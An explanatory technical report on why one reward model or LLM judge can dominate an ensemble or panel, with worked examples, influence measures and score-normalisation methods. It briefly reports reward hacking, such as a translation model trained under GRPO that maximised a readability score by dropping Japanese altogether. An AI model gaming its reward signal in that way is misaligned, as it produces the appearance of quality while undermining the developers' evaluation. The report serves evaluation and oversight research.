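# Single dominant evaluators in reward model ensembles and LLM judge panels

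## What it means for one evaluator to dominate

Developers of language models cannot have people read every answer their systems produce, so they score most answers with other models. Each of these evaluators has faults, so developers often combine the scores of several. Reward models combined this way form an ensemble, and LLM judges form a panel. Developers want the combined score to reflect all the members, but sometimes one member dominates, meaning that the score mostly reflects that evaluator, whatever weight the developer meant it to have.

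### Reward models and LLM judges

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, a prediction of how much people would like the answer. Developers train it on pairs: a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The usual link between those marks and the model's numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of answers a and b, the chance that a person prefers a is

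P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the fit unchanged. One reward model can therefore score an answer at 2 and another can score it at 40 while both match the human choices equally well. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) had to correct for this before they could sensibly take a median or a minimum across models. They added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

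An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to score an answer or choose between two. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) defines it as the language model, a rubric that sets the qualities to score and the range of the scores, and a parser, the code that extracts the numbers from the model's text. When the text is malformed or the model refuses to answer, the parser commonly returns a fixed score such as zero. Judges also have biases. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger of eight judges on a test set of paired answers, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and the small model Qwen3-1.7B changed 32%.

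Combining several evaluators can help because their errors may differ and partly cancel. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and size that differed only in their random seeds. The models had similar accuracy on ordinary held-out data. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Summaries selected by averaging five such models beat those of the starting model on 90% of prompts, as judged by a larger reward model, compared with 85.3% for the average single reward model. Variety also helped in *BaseReward* (2025), where adding a model trained only on text to an ensemble for images and text raised the ensemble's average on text benchmarks from 80.7 to 82.7.

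*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, if the members' scores are right on average, a model trained on the ensemble approaches the best attainable result at a rate of 1/√n as the number of members n grows. If the members share a bias, the ensemble still converges, but to the biased target.

### What developers do with the combined score

The simplest use of a judge panel is to rank systems. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, uses a panel of three judges to score each model's work. It excludes any judge from the same vendor as the model being tested.

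In best-of-n selection, a developer samples n answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest combined score. A single evaluator that badly overrates one answer in sixteen can therefore determine which answer the user reads.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) set out. The model in training writes a group of answers to the same question, 64 of them in the DeepSeekMath experiments. An evaluator scores each answer, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. With several evaluators, GRPO adds up their scores first and normalises the total. A dominant member does the most damage here because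 the model keeps moving towards whatever that member rewards, and training hard enough on a learned score can lower true quality while the score rises (overoptimisation).

For all of these uses the developer needs an aggregation rule, the formula that turns the members' verdicts into one. The rules in this report are:

- Mean: add the members' scores and divide by their number.
- Median: take the middle score.
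- Trimmed mean: drop a fixed share of the most extreme scores and average the rest.
- Minimum: take the lowest score.
- Variance-penalised mean: take the mean and subtract a penalty that grows with the spread of the scores.
- Geometric median: where each member scores several qualities at once, take the point with the smallest total distance to all the members' score lists.
- Rank-based rules: turn each member's scores into an order or a vote, and combine those.

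### An example with three evaluators

Suppose three evaluators, A, B and C, score four answers to the same prompt. A and B use a scale from 0 to 1. C uses a wider one, as an unadjusted reward model might.

| Answer | A | B | C | Raw mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.9 | 0.8 | −4 | −0.77 |
| x | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.87 |
| y | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.90 |
| z | 0.2 | 0.1 | 6 | 2.10 |

The raw mean selects z, which A and B both rank last, and reproduces C's entire order: z, y, x, w. A and B agree on five of the six pairs of answers. C orders all five the opposite way, and the mean matches C on each, even though every member has a nominal weight of one third. If the four answers formed a group in GRPO, z would get the largest positive advantage and w, which A ranks first, would get the only negative one.

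### Four routes to dominance

C dominates because its scores vary more, spanning ten points while A's span 0.7. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that in reinforcement learning, when groups are large and members' scores are uncorrelated, the correlation between one member's score and the advantage equals that member's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two such members have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, about 5.1. The correlations are then about 0.2 and 0.98, so the training signal is almost a copy of the second member's score. One member can still dominate when there are three. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), two of three rewards are almost perfectly correlated with each other, yet the variance of the third alone makes up about 91% of the variance of the total.

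Ichihara and colleagues also show the effect in practice. They trained small language models to translate English into Japanese using two scores, one for accuracy (BLEURT) and one for how easy the Japanese is to read (jReadability). The readability score varied more. With plain GRPO, a Llama model's readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its "translations" was a simple English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. All the values they report for both scores lie between 0 and 1, so a shared nominal range doesn't prevent one score from dominating. Dominance depends on how much each score varies across the answers being compared.

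An evaluator with extreme or biased scores can dominate even when every member uses the same scale. Acharya and colleagues recorded how often judges failed to return a readable score, in which case the parser entered a zero. The failure rate across 13 judges averaged 0.6% on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, but the smallest judge, Gemma-4B, failed on 33% of the second benchmark's multilingual items. If two judges give an answer 4 out of 5 and the parser enters a zero for a third, the mean drops from 4 to 2.67, probably below the mean for some worse answer that received a readable score from all three.

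Acharya and colleagues prove that when a panel averages its scores, one faulty judge can cause unlimited bias, however large the panel. The average divides that judge's error by the number of judges, but the error can be any size. This requires the parser to accept out-of-range scores. If the developer clips all scores to the range from 0 to 5, one judge in three can shift the mean by at most 1.67 points, which is still enough to reorder close answers. A judge that gives every answer close to full marks inflates every average by about the same amount, so it hardly affects which answer wins. Errors that affect only some answers do more harm to a ranking.

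Some rules give a member a veto. Under the minimum, an answer gets the lowest score that any member gives it, so w in the table would get −4 because of C alone. A member can block an answer this way, but it cannot raise the answer's score above the lowest one given by the other members. Developers choose the minimum and other conservative rules because an answer that one member scores high and another scores low may be exploiting a flaw in the first. However, these rules give far too much influence to a member that is too harsh or whose scale is lower than the others'.

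The last route involves a bloc, several members that act as one. In a panel of three that takes the median score, a lone outlier is ignored. But if two of the judges always give the same score, that score is always the median, and the third judge has no effect. Real judges do not match perfectly, but they are more alike than their different makers would suggest. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine carried about as much information as two independent judges. A bloc can also include the whole ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant on the average of five reward models, the share of answers written as lists rose to roughly 50%. In the human preference data, it was about 8% among both preferred and rejected answers. Averaging could not remove a bias toward lists that the reward models shared.

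### Influence is not the same as harm

The table doesn't show that z is a bad answer. C may be the best evaluator, and A and B may be two versions of the same model with the same blind spot, in which case the raw mean favored the right answer by accident. A developer can calculate an evaluator's influence from the scores alone, but needs an outside standard, such as human labels, to find out whether z is a good answer.

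Developers sometimes want one member to dominate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that the panel matched or did worse than its best single member, so letting that member decide everything would have worked at least as well. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), on training models that fill in missing parts of images, weights each reward model by its score in a GPT-4 evaluation so that better ones have more influence. C's influence is a problem because nobody chose it and it comes from the width of C's scale, which is not evidence of accuracy.

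Accidental dominance does not always make a model worse overall. In the translation experiments, plain GRPO also pushed a Japanese model called Sarashina towards readability, and its accuracy score fell from 0.66 to 0.62. An LLM judge that considered both accuracy and readability still preferred its translations to the untrained model's 66% of the time. The figure was 76.8% when Ichihara and colleagues gave the two scores equal influence, so the imbalance hurt Sarashina's results, but much less than it hurt those of the Llama model, whose translations won only 35.6% of such comparisons.

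### Dominant evaluators and Arrow's dictator

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective one, has a similar-sounding concept, the dictator. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with more than two alternatives, no method of combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that there be no dictator. *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a dictator as a person whose strict preferences always match the collective ranking, for every combination of individual preferences the method might face. Other people's preferences can affect the ranking only where the dictator is indifferent.

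C is not a dictator in this sense, even though the mean ranking matched C's on every pair. If B had given y a score of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the mean would have put x above y, against C's order. Arrow's condition either holds or fails for a rule across all possible inputs, whereas dominance, as this report uses the word, is a matter of degree and depends on the actual scores. Arrow's framework also uses only rankings, not strengths of preference, so an evaluator can't gain influence by using a wider scale.

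A dictator in Arrow's sense may also have no power at all. The encyclopedia's example is Zelig, a conformist on a committee of three who always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. Zelig and that neighbor always form a majority, so Zelig meets the formal definition despite only following someone else. Similarly, a judge that matches its panel's verdict nearly every time may be deciding it or may just hold the most typical views, and a developer cannot tell which from the rate of agreement alone.

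## Measuring how much each evaluator decides

To tell whether a judge decides its panel's verdicts or merely agrees with them, a developer needs a log of every judge's score for every answer. The developer can then calculate the measurements below from that log without any new model calls.

### Effective weight

When the aggregation rule is a sum or a mean, the variation in the combined score can be divided exactly among the members. The division uses covariance, which measures how two sets of scores move together. Covariance is positive if answers that score high with one member tend to score high with the other, and negative if they tend to score low. The covariance of a set of scores with itself is its variance, the usual measure of spread.

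Let T be the total of the members' scores S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ. The variance of T is its covariance with itself, and covariance with a sum splits into one term for each part of the sum:

Var(T) = Cov(T, T) = Cov(S₁, T) + Cov(S₂, T) + … + Cov(Sₙ, T)

Dividing both sides by Var(T) gives

1 = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ, where eᵢ = Cov(Sᵢ, T) / Var(T)

Each eᵢ is a member's effective weight, and these weights always add up to one. Using the mean instead of the sum gives the same weights, because the division by n cancels. If the developer multiplies the scores by nominal weights before adding them, Sᵢ is the score after that multiplication.

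A member's covariance with the total is its own variance plus its covariance with every other member. For the three evaluators and four answers in the earlier example, the figures are:

| | With A | With B | With C | With the total | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.073 | 0.084 | −0.913 | −0.756 | −8% |
| B | 0.084 | 0.112 | −0.931 | −0.736 | −8% |
| C | −0.913 | −0.931 | 12.688 | 10.844 | 116% |

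The variance of the total is 9.352, which is less than C's own variance of 12.688. A and B have negative weights because they mostly rank the answers the opposite way from C, which cancels about a quarter of C's variance. The total still ranks the answers in the same order as C. Even though A's weight is negative, an answer's total would still rise if A gave it a higher score.

Covariances between members can also raise an effective weight. In the example from Hu and colleagues, the third reward's own variance gives it an effective weight of 91%, and small positive covariances with the other two rewards raise that to 93%.

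### Why equal weights do not give equal influence

The idea comes from educational and psychological testing, where an exam board that averages marks from several papers has the same problem as a developer with several reward models. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) credit the term "effective weight" to Stanley and Wang's work from 1968 and 1970. They examine the same problem in composite indices, such as university league tables.

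Their opening example is a dean who averages three measures of each professor's work, which are publications, teaching and administration. Each has a nominal weight of one third. If the three are uncorrelated, and publications have a variance of 7 while the others each have a variance of 1, the effective weights are 7/9 for publications and 1/9 for each of the others. The dean can make the effective weights equal by rescaling the measures to have the same spread. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, the effective weights after rescaling are 23% for publications and 39% for each of the other two, because measures that agree reinforce each other in the average.

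Equal spread is therefore not enough to give evaluators equal influence. Ichihara and colleagues prove that if a developer normalises K rewards separately and the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, which corresponds to an effective weight of 1/K. This equality fails when the rewards are correlated.

Unequal nominal weights can mislead too. When members' scores are uncorrelated and equally spread, effective weights are proportional to the squares of the nominal ones, so nominal weights of 1.0 and 0.5 give effective weights of 80% and 20%. Positive correlation narrows this gap. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to call software tools, with a weight of 1.0 on accuracy and 0.5 on format. Their figures imply a correlation of about 0.65 between the two rewards, which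 makes the effective weights roughly 70% and 30%. Covariance between the rewards accounted for 34% of the variance of the weighted sum, rising to 49% with three rewards and 57% with four.

When evaluators' scores are strongly correlated, their nominal weights hardly matter. The 2009 Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to compare countries, gave its four components nominal weights between 11% and 33%. Paruolo and colleagues found all four about equally influential, because countries that do well on one tend to do well on the rest. They call such weights "little more than cosmetic". Adjusting the weights in a panel of judges with strongly correlated scores will probably have little effect too. Paruolo and colleagues also checked whether different weights could give each component of an index the influence its designers had announced. For four of the five indices they tested,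 no set of positive weights could.

Whether any of this is a fault depends on what the developer meant by the weights. Olaleye and colleagues distinguish two meanings. If a weight is the value of one point of a reward, the weighted sum of the raw rewards is already correct and correlation calls for no adjustment. If a weight is how much a reward should count apart from what it shares with the others, the sum overcounts the shared part. With LLM judges, the shared part may well be the quality the developer wants to measure, so an effective weight far from the nominal one is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove an error.

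Paruolo and colleagues prefer another measure, the "main effect". They object that an effective weight can be negative, so it can't be a literal share of the variance, and that it captures only linear relationships. The main effect is the fraction by which the variance of the combined score would fall, on average, if one component were held fixed. When the relationship is linear, this equals the squared correlation between the component and the combined score. The main effect is never negative, which is a drawback when looking for a dominant evaluator. In the running example, the squared correlations are 0.99 for C, 0.84 for A and 0.52 for B. A looks highly influential, but its scores run almost exactly opposite to C's, and the combined score follows C.

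### Removing one member at a time

Effective weights describe sums and means. A check that works for any aggregation rule is to remove a member, recompute the result from the other members' logged scores, and count how often the winner changes.

In the running example, removing either A or B from the mean leaves z as the winner. Removing C makes w win, although the full panel ranked it last. The same check also detects a veto. Under the minimum, x wins, and it still wins if either A or B is removed. Removing C makes w win again, because only C's score of −4 was blocking it.

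In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) applied this check to a panel with no dominant member. Four LLM judges from different developers ruled on 378 actions in a scripted policy exercise. Each judge set the minimum roll on a 20-sided die for the action to succeed, and the median of the four numbers became the threshold. Dropping one judge and taking the median of the rest, with the die rolls unchanged, altered 3.8% of outcomes. The median moved by 0.78 to 0.89 points on average, depending on which judge was dropped, so the four had almost equal influence.

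A developer who tracks only the pass rate can miss most of the outcomes that an evaluator changes. Epstein's panel changed 40 of the 378 outcomes compared with a fixed rulebook, but because the changes ran in both directions, the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. Even a low rate of change can greatly affect one conclusion. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings, and four of the six alternative adjudicators that Epstein tried changed how often that finding appeared.

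A serious weakness of the removal check is that it can miss the influence of duplicate evaluators. Suppose the developer adds an exact copy of C to the example, making a panel of four. Under the mean, z wins, and it still wins after any single member is removed, so by this check no member has any influence. But removing both C and its copy makes w the winner. Effective weights handle this case better because they can be added together. C and its copy have about 54% each, so the pair has about 108%.

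Evaluators in real panels are rarely exact duplicates, but near-duplicates have the same effect. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation*, Jung, Rho and colleagues (2026) chose among generated video clips with sound, using one evaluator for how well the video matched the prompt and one for how well sound and picture matched. They then added two more evaluators that concerned sound, so that three of the four did. With one of their two generators, the average gain on measures of fidelity to the prompt fell from 20.7% to 13.9%, while the gain on measures of how well sound and picture matched rose from 28.0% to 30.0%.

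The developer should therefore also remove members in groups, starting with models from the same family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) built panels from four families of open-weight models and found that a panel's composition changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel that balanced the families. Models from different families can also share errors, which a later section covers.

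Removing an evaluator also changes the size of the panel. The median of three scores is the middle one, but the median of two is their average. In the running example, the median selects x, but removing C makes w the winner by 0.85 to 0.80. Part of that change comes from the switch to averaging, and the margin is small. A developer should record how far the scores moved as well as whether the winner changed.

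### Correlation with the result

Another common check is the rank correlation between each member's scores and the combined score. It is +1 when the two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In the running example, the correlation is +1 for C, −0.8 for B and −1 for A.

High agreement between a member and the panel's result may only mean that the member sides with the majority. The agreement is also inflated because the result includes the member's own score. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) describe a similar overlap in *AlienBench*, where they removed one of ten components from a benchmark score. The new ranking had a correlation of at least 0.93 with the old one, but they note that high values are expected when two scores share nine components.

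A second correlation, between the member's scores and the combined score of the others, solves this problem. C's correlation with the mean of A and B is −1, but its correlation with the full result is +1. Only a member that overrides the others can produce such a gap. If both correlations are high, the member's scores may be typical, or it may belong to a group that scores alike.

Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen used the second kind of correlation on their own panel. In their benchmark, ten language models describe alien creatures, and three judges score how much each creature differs from animals on Earth. The ranking from GPT-5.4 had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking from the other two judges. The figure was 0.94 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, so no judge's ranking was very different from that of the other two. However, seven of the ten models changed places in Gemini's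 comparison and only four in Claude's, although Claude's correlation was lower. Rank correlation falls more after one large move than after several small ones, so a developer who publishes a ranking should also report how many models change places.

### How often a member is pivotal

A member is pivotal for a verdict if changing that member's vote alone would have changed the verdict. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) applies this definition to panels that decide by majority. In a panel with an odd number of judges, one vote can change the verdict only when the margin is a single vote. In a 4–3 split, only the four judges on the winning side are pivotal, since any one of them could have reversed the verdict. A developer can compare judges by counting how often each one is on the winning side of such a split.

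When a panel has an even number of judges, the tie rule affects whether a single vote can change the verdict. Suppose six judges vote on whether a piece of code is correct, and ties count as "incorrect". With three votes for "correct", one more would change the verdict, and with four, one fewer would. With two, changing a single vote would not change the verdict, although the margin is the same as with four.

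In Shu's main experiment, seven judges marked 3,241 pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and 16.2% of the panel's verdicts were decided by one vote. No single judge could have changed the other 83.8% by voting differently. The close verdicts were also the least reliable, with the panel right on 62.1% of them, compared with 82.4% overall. Shu also took 15 cases of one judge voting on one closely contested piece of code and ran each five times. In three of the 15 cases, the judge gave at least one different verdict.

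A member's influence depends heavily on the aggregation rule. In the running example, C decides all six pairs of answers when the scores are averaged. If A, B and C took a majority vote on each pair instead, B would be pivotal on all six, A on five and C on only one.

This check does not detect large blocs. If four judges in a panel of five always vote the same way, every verdict is 5–0 or 4–1, so no judge is ever pivotal even though the bloc decides everything. When scores are averaged and have no bounds, every member is pivotal for every result, because a large enough number from any of them would change the winner. A useful version of the definition replaces the member's score only with other scores it has given.

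### Which answers to measure on

All these figures describe a panel's behavior on a particular set of answers. Shu's seven judges split 4–3 on 16.2% of the code in the main experiment but on 27% of the solutions to harder programming problems. A judge may decide many more verdicts on hard problems than on easy ones, so a developer should measure its influence on the kind of answers the system will judge in use.

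The variances and covariances should also be computed from the score differences that affect the decision. In best-of-n and GRPO, answers compete only with other answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model scores every answer to a coding question 20 points higher than every answer to a history question. This gap gives the model a large variance and effective weight across the whole log, but it never affects which answer wins. The developer can remove this effect by subtracting each member's average score for a prompt from its scores for that prompt before computing the covariances. For ranking systems on a benchmark, the relevant scores are each judge's averages for each system, because a judge's random errors on single answers mostly cancel over hundreds of answers.

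Each evaluator's influence changes during training because the answers change. In Olaleye and colleagues' runs with three and four rewards, the estimated correlation between the format and length rewards at times reached 1.000, well above its average, so the two acted as a single reward. A developer who measured effective weights only before training would miss this, so it makes sense to log them throughout.

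### Accuracy beside influence

None of these checks can show whether a member's influence is good or bad, so the developer should also get correct labels for a sample of the same answers and record each member's accuracy next to its influence.

A judge's influence on the panel's decision can be badly matched to its accuracy. On Shu's code, the best single judge, GLM-5-Turbo, was right 87.2% of the time, while the panel of seven was right 82.4%. When *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* removed each of its nine judges in turn, accuracy improved in six cases. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 percentage points. The three judges whose removal lowered accuracy included the two most accurate.

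Raw accuracy can also mislead, because in Shu's data it largely rewards leniency. Since 80.4% of the code was correct, a judge that accepted everything would have been right 80.4% of the time. Five of the seven judges did worse. One of them, Doubao-Seed-1.6, rejected 52.6% of the code and was right only 58.5% of the time. Shu therefore also reports the Matthews correlation coefficient, which gives no credit for always returning the more common verdict. GLM-5-Turbo still ranks first on that measure.

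A judge's accuracy also varies by task. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest single judge of whether a summary was faithful to its source, but one of the weakest judges of whether it was complete. Averaging accuracy over both tasks would hide cases where a judge's influence is justified on only one of them.

Labels are also the only way to find a view that every member shares. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared LLM judges with human examiners on essays from the Thai bar exam. In a small panel of LLMs, the agreement coefficient stayed between 0.73 and 0.80 when any one model was left out, so no single model was responsible for the high agreement. The human examiners had split over how to mark a point that the regulations did not cover. None of the 26 LLM judges in a wider panel reproduced the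 minority examiner's reading.

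## Putting scores on a common scale

When one member dominates because its scores vary more than the others', the developer can rescale every member's scores before combining them. This means choosing a zero point and a unit for each member. Comparison data does not determine a reward model's zero point, and members from different sources rarely share a unit.

### The free constant in Bradley-Terry scores

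Because Bradley-Terry training uses only score differences, a reward model that gives answer y to prompt x a score of r(x, y) could equally well give it

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

The constant C(x) can differ from prompt to prompt, so a developer can't remove it by subtracting one number from all of a model's scores.

Under the mean, the constants don't affect which answer wins, because each one shifts every answer to the prompt by the same amount. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that medians and minima become meaningless. Suppose one reward model scores answers p and q at 3 and 2, and another scores them at 0 and 1. If a third model has a constant of +50 for this prompt, its scores are always the highest, so the median is the higher of the other two scores, which is 3 for p and 2 for q. If its constant is −50, the median is the lower of the two, which is 0 for p and 1 for q. The winner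 changes from p to q, although each model still ranks the two answers in the same order. Under the minimum, the third model alone determines the winner if its constant is −50 and has no effect if its constant is +50.

A penalty for disagreement has the same problem, since most of the measured disagreement would come from the constants. Some conservative rules still work with a constant that all members share. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule whose result rises by c when every score rises by c, but constants that differ between members still distort the result.

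Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constants with the training penalty mentioned earlier. Ordinary training maximises J(r), the average log-probability that the model gives to people's choices. They maximise this instead:

J_reg(r) = J(r) − η · E[(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²]

Here y⁺ is the answer people preferred, y⁻ is the one they rejected, E is the average over all pairs, and η is a small positive number. (Their paper prints a plus sign before the penalty, but the formula needs a minus sign because training maximises J.)

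Changing C(x) doesn't change J(r), so the penalty alone determines the constant. For a prompt with one training pair, the penalty is smallest when the two scores add up to zero, so scores of 3 and 2 become 0.5 and −0.5. The one-point gap, which represents the preference, stays the same. But the penalty applies only to training pairs, so members may still have different constants on new prompts. Reward models trained on labels for single answers, such as whether a summary is factually correct, have no free constant and don't need this correction.

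### How much identically trained reward models differ

In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models independently on the same data with the same settings, using Gemma-2B-IT as the base model (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*). They scored pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark that marks one answer in each pair as better. For each pair, they calculated the variance across the ten models of the better answer's score, and of the difference between the two answers' scores, which cancels any constant a model adds to both.

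| Part of RewardBench | Variance of the better answer's score | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

The scores run from 1 to 20, and a variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 points. If a model's deviations on the two answers were unrelated, the variance of the difference between its scores would be about twice the variance of a single score. On Reasoning, it was about a hundredth of that expected value, so nearly all the spread came from constants that models added to both scores. On Chat, it was more than a quarter of the expected value, so the models also disagreed about how much better one answer was than the other. Much of this disagreement came from a minority of pairs, since the median variance of the difference on Chat-Hard was only 0.24.

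### Z-scores over a dataset

A z-score says how many standard deviations a score lies above or below the average. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CSPF*, calculate it for each reward model as

z = (s − μ) / max(σ, ε)

where s is the raw score, μ and σ are that model's average and standard deviation over a training set, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. They then keep μ and σ fixed, so each member has the same zero point and unit for every prompt.

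This can go wrong when a member's scores vary more between prompts than between answers to the same prompt. The reward model described earlier scores coding answers 20 points above history answers. If there are equal numbers of each and the standard deviation among answers to any one prompt is 1, the standard deviation over the whole dataset is about 10, and dividing by it shrinks a one-point lead to 0.1. A member that was at risk of dominating then has almost no influence on which answer wins. The developer can avoid this by first subtracting each prompt's average score, as when measuring influence, and then dividing by the standard deviation of what remains.

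Equal scales also give weak members as much influence as strong ones. Zhang and colleagues averaged the z-scores of three reward models and checked them against people's choices between chatbot answers on LM-Arena. Skywork-V2 alone matched people on 60.4% of pairs, ArmoRM on 54.6% and OffsetBias on 48.6%. The average matched on 56.5%, which was worse than Skywork-V2 alone. On another set of human preferences, the average scored 58.9% and Skywork-V2 scored 60.2%.

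The CSPF method itself, which trains a network on the three models' internal states, reached 68.0% on LM-Arena. Unlike the simple average, it learned from human preference labels on LM-Arena. A network trained the same way on Skywork-V2's internal states alone reached 66.8%, so most of the gain came from the labels rather than from combining models.

### Z-scores within a prompt

Alternatively, the developer can calculate the average and standard deviation from the n answers to a single prompt. This removes the constant C(x) and gives each member the same spread on that prompt. In the running example, the scores become:

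| Answer | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1.30 | 0.82 | −1.47 | 0.65 |
| x | 0.56 | 1.12 | −0.07 | 1.61 |
| y | −0.56 | −0.67 | 0.21 | −1.02 |
| z | −1.30 | −1.27 | 1.33 | −1.24 |

Now x wins, and z, which won on raw scores, comes last. C's effective weight falls from 116% to −53%, while A's and B's rise to 70% and 82%. Because A and B mostly agree, together they now outvote C. This is an improvement only if A and B are right, or at least reached their verdicts independently.

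Within-prompt z-scores also limit the effect of an extreme score. If one of n answers scores d above the group's average, the other n − 1 deviations must add up to −d. The variance is smallest when those deviations are all equal, and it is then d²/(n − 1). No z-score can therefore exceed √(n − 1), even if a faulty reward model returns a million for one answer. The limit is 1.73 for four answers, 3.87 for 16 and 7.94 for 64. These figures use the standard deviation that divides by n, and dividing by n − 1 gives slightly lower limits.

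The limit is still high enough for one member to overrule two. Suppose two judges put 16 answers in the same order with evenly spaced scores, so that their favorite gets 1.63 from each. A third judge gives one answer a higher score and the other 15 the same lower score. That answer gets 3.87 from this judge and wins even if the other two rank it tenth.

### Median-based scaling

One extreme score from a member shifts its average and inflates its standard deviation, which squeezes its other z-scores together. If C scored z at 600 instead of 6, its z-scores for w, x and y would all be between −0.60 and −0.56. C's low score for w would then have almost no effect, and w would win.

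Median-based scaling avoids this by subtracting the median from each score and dividing the result by the median absolute deviation (MAD). *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) defines the MAD as the median distance of the scores from their median, and uses it to pay evaluators more when their scores are close to the group's. Here the developer would calculate it from one member's scores for the different answers. C's original scores have a median of 1.5 and a MAD of 2.5, so they become −2.2, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.8. When A's and B's scores are scaled the same way, x wins with a total of 1.57.

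When C scores z at 600, the MAD rises only to 3 and the scores for w, x and y stay distinct. But z gets a scaled score of 199.5 and wins. Median-based scaling doesn't limit extreme scores, so the developer has to add a limit. With scaled scores capped at ±3, x wins again. The method also fails when more than half of a member's scores are identical, because the MAD is then zero. Such ties are common with LLM judges that give whole-number ratings from 1 to 5.

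### The log-sigmoid transform

In a Bradley-Terry model, each difference in scores corresponds to a probability. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use this to give the sum of several scores a meaning. They choose a reference answer for each prompt and count an answer as good if people would prefer it to the reference. The transformed score is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good:

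u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

Subtracting the reference's score cancels the constant C(x). Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the members' judgements are independent, the sum is the log-probability that the answer is good by every member's standard. Wang and colleagues describe this as a logical AND.

In one of their examples, one answer has a 0.9 chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities, while another has a 0.45 chance on one and a 0.99 chance on the other. The plain sum of raw Bradley-Terry scores, measured from the reference, is about 4.4 for both answers. The transformed sum is higher for the balanced answer because its chance of beating the reference on both qualities is 0.81, compared with 0.45 for the other answer.

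The transform also reduces the gain from raising an already high score. If one answer has a 0.99 chance of beating the reference and another has a 0.999 chance, training on raw scores can make the second answer ten times more likely relative to the first. With transformed scores, the factor is 1.01. But the transform is nearly linear well below the reference, so a member can lower an answer's score without limit, and a very harsh member can come close to vetoing it.

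Wang and colleagues tested the method with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness. For helpfulness, the reference was the estimated 85th percentile of scores from 64 sampled answers to each prompt. They trained a small PaLM 2 model with different penalties for moving away from its starting point, and the transformed sum did better than the raw sum at every penalty strength.

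Assuming independence is reasonable for helpfulness and harmlessness, but much less so for an ensemble whose members all predict the same preferences. If five nearly identical models each output a 0.9 probability that an answer is good, the product is 0.59, although together they provide little more information than one model. When Zhang and colleagues added log-sigmoid scores from their three reward models, the totals matched human preferences on 56.6% of LM-Arena pairs, almost the same as with averaged z-scores.

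The transform doesn't correct for different units either. In the running example, using each member's median score as its reference gives totals of −6.61 for w, −2.13 for x, −2.07 for y and −1.84 for z, which is still C's order. The formula treats every score as a Bradley-Terry score, and on that scale the gaps of less than one point between A's scores mean little. A panel that mixes reward models with judges scoring from 0 to 1 needs another method, or a conversion to common units first.

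### Calibration against a common target

None of these methods checks whether a point from one member represents as much quality as a point from another. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recommends mapping the judges to a common scale on answers that the developer doesn't use for selection, training or the final evaluation. If each step on a judge's scale represents the same amount of quality, subtracting a constant and dividing by another is enough. Otherwise, the developer should learn the mapping from a target that is the same for all members. According to the paper, converting scores to ranks isn't enough to justify adding them.

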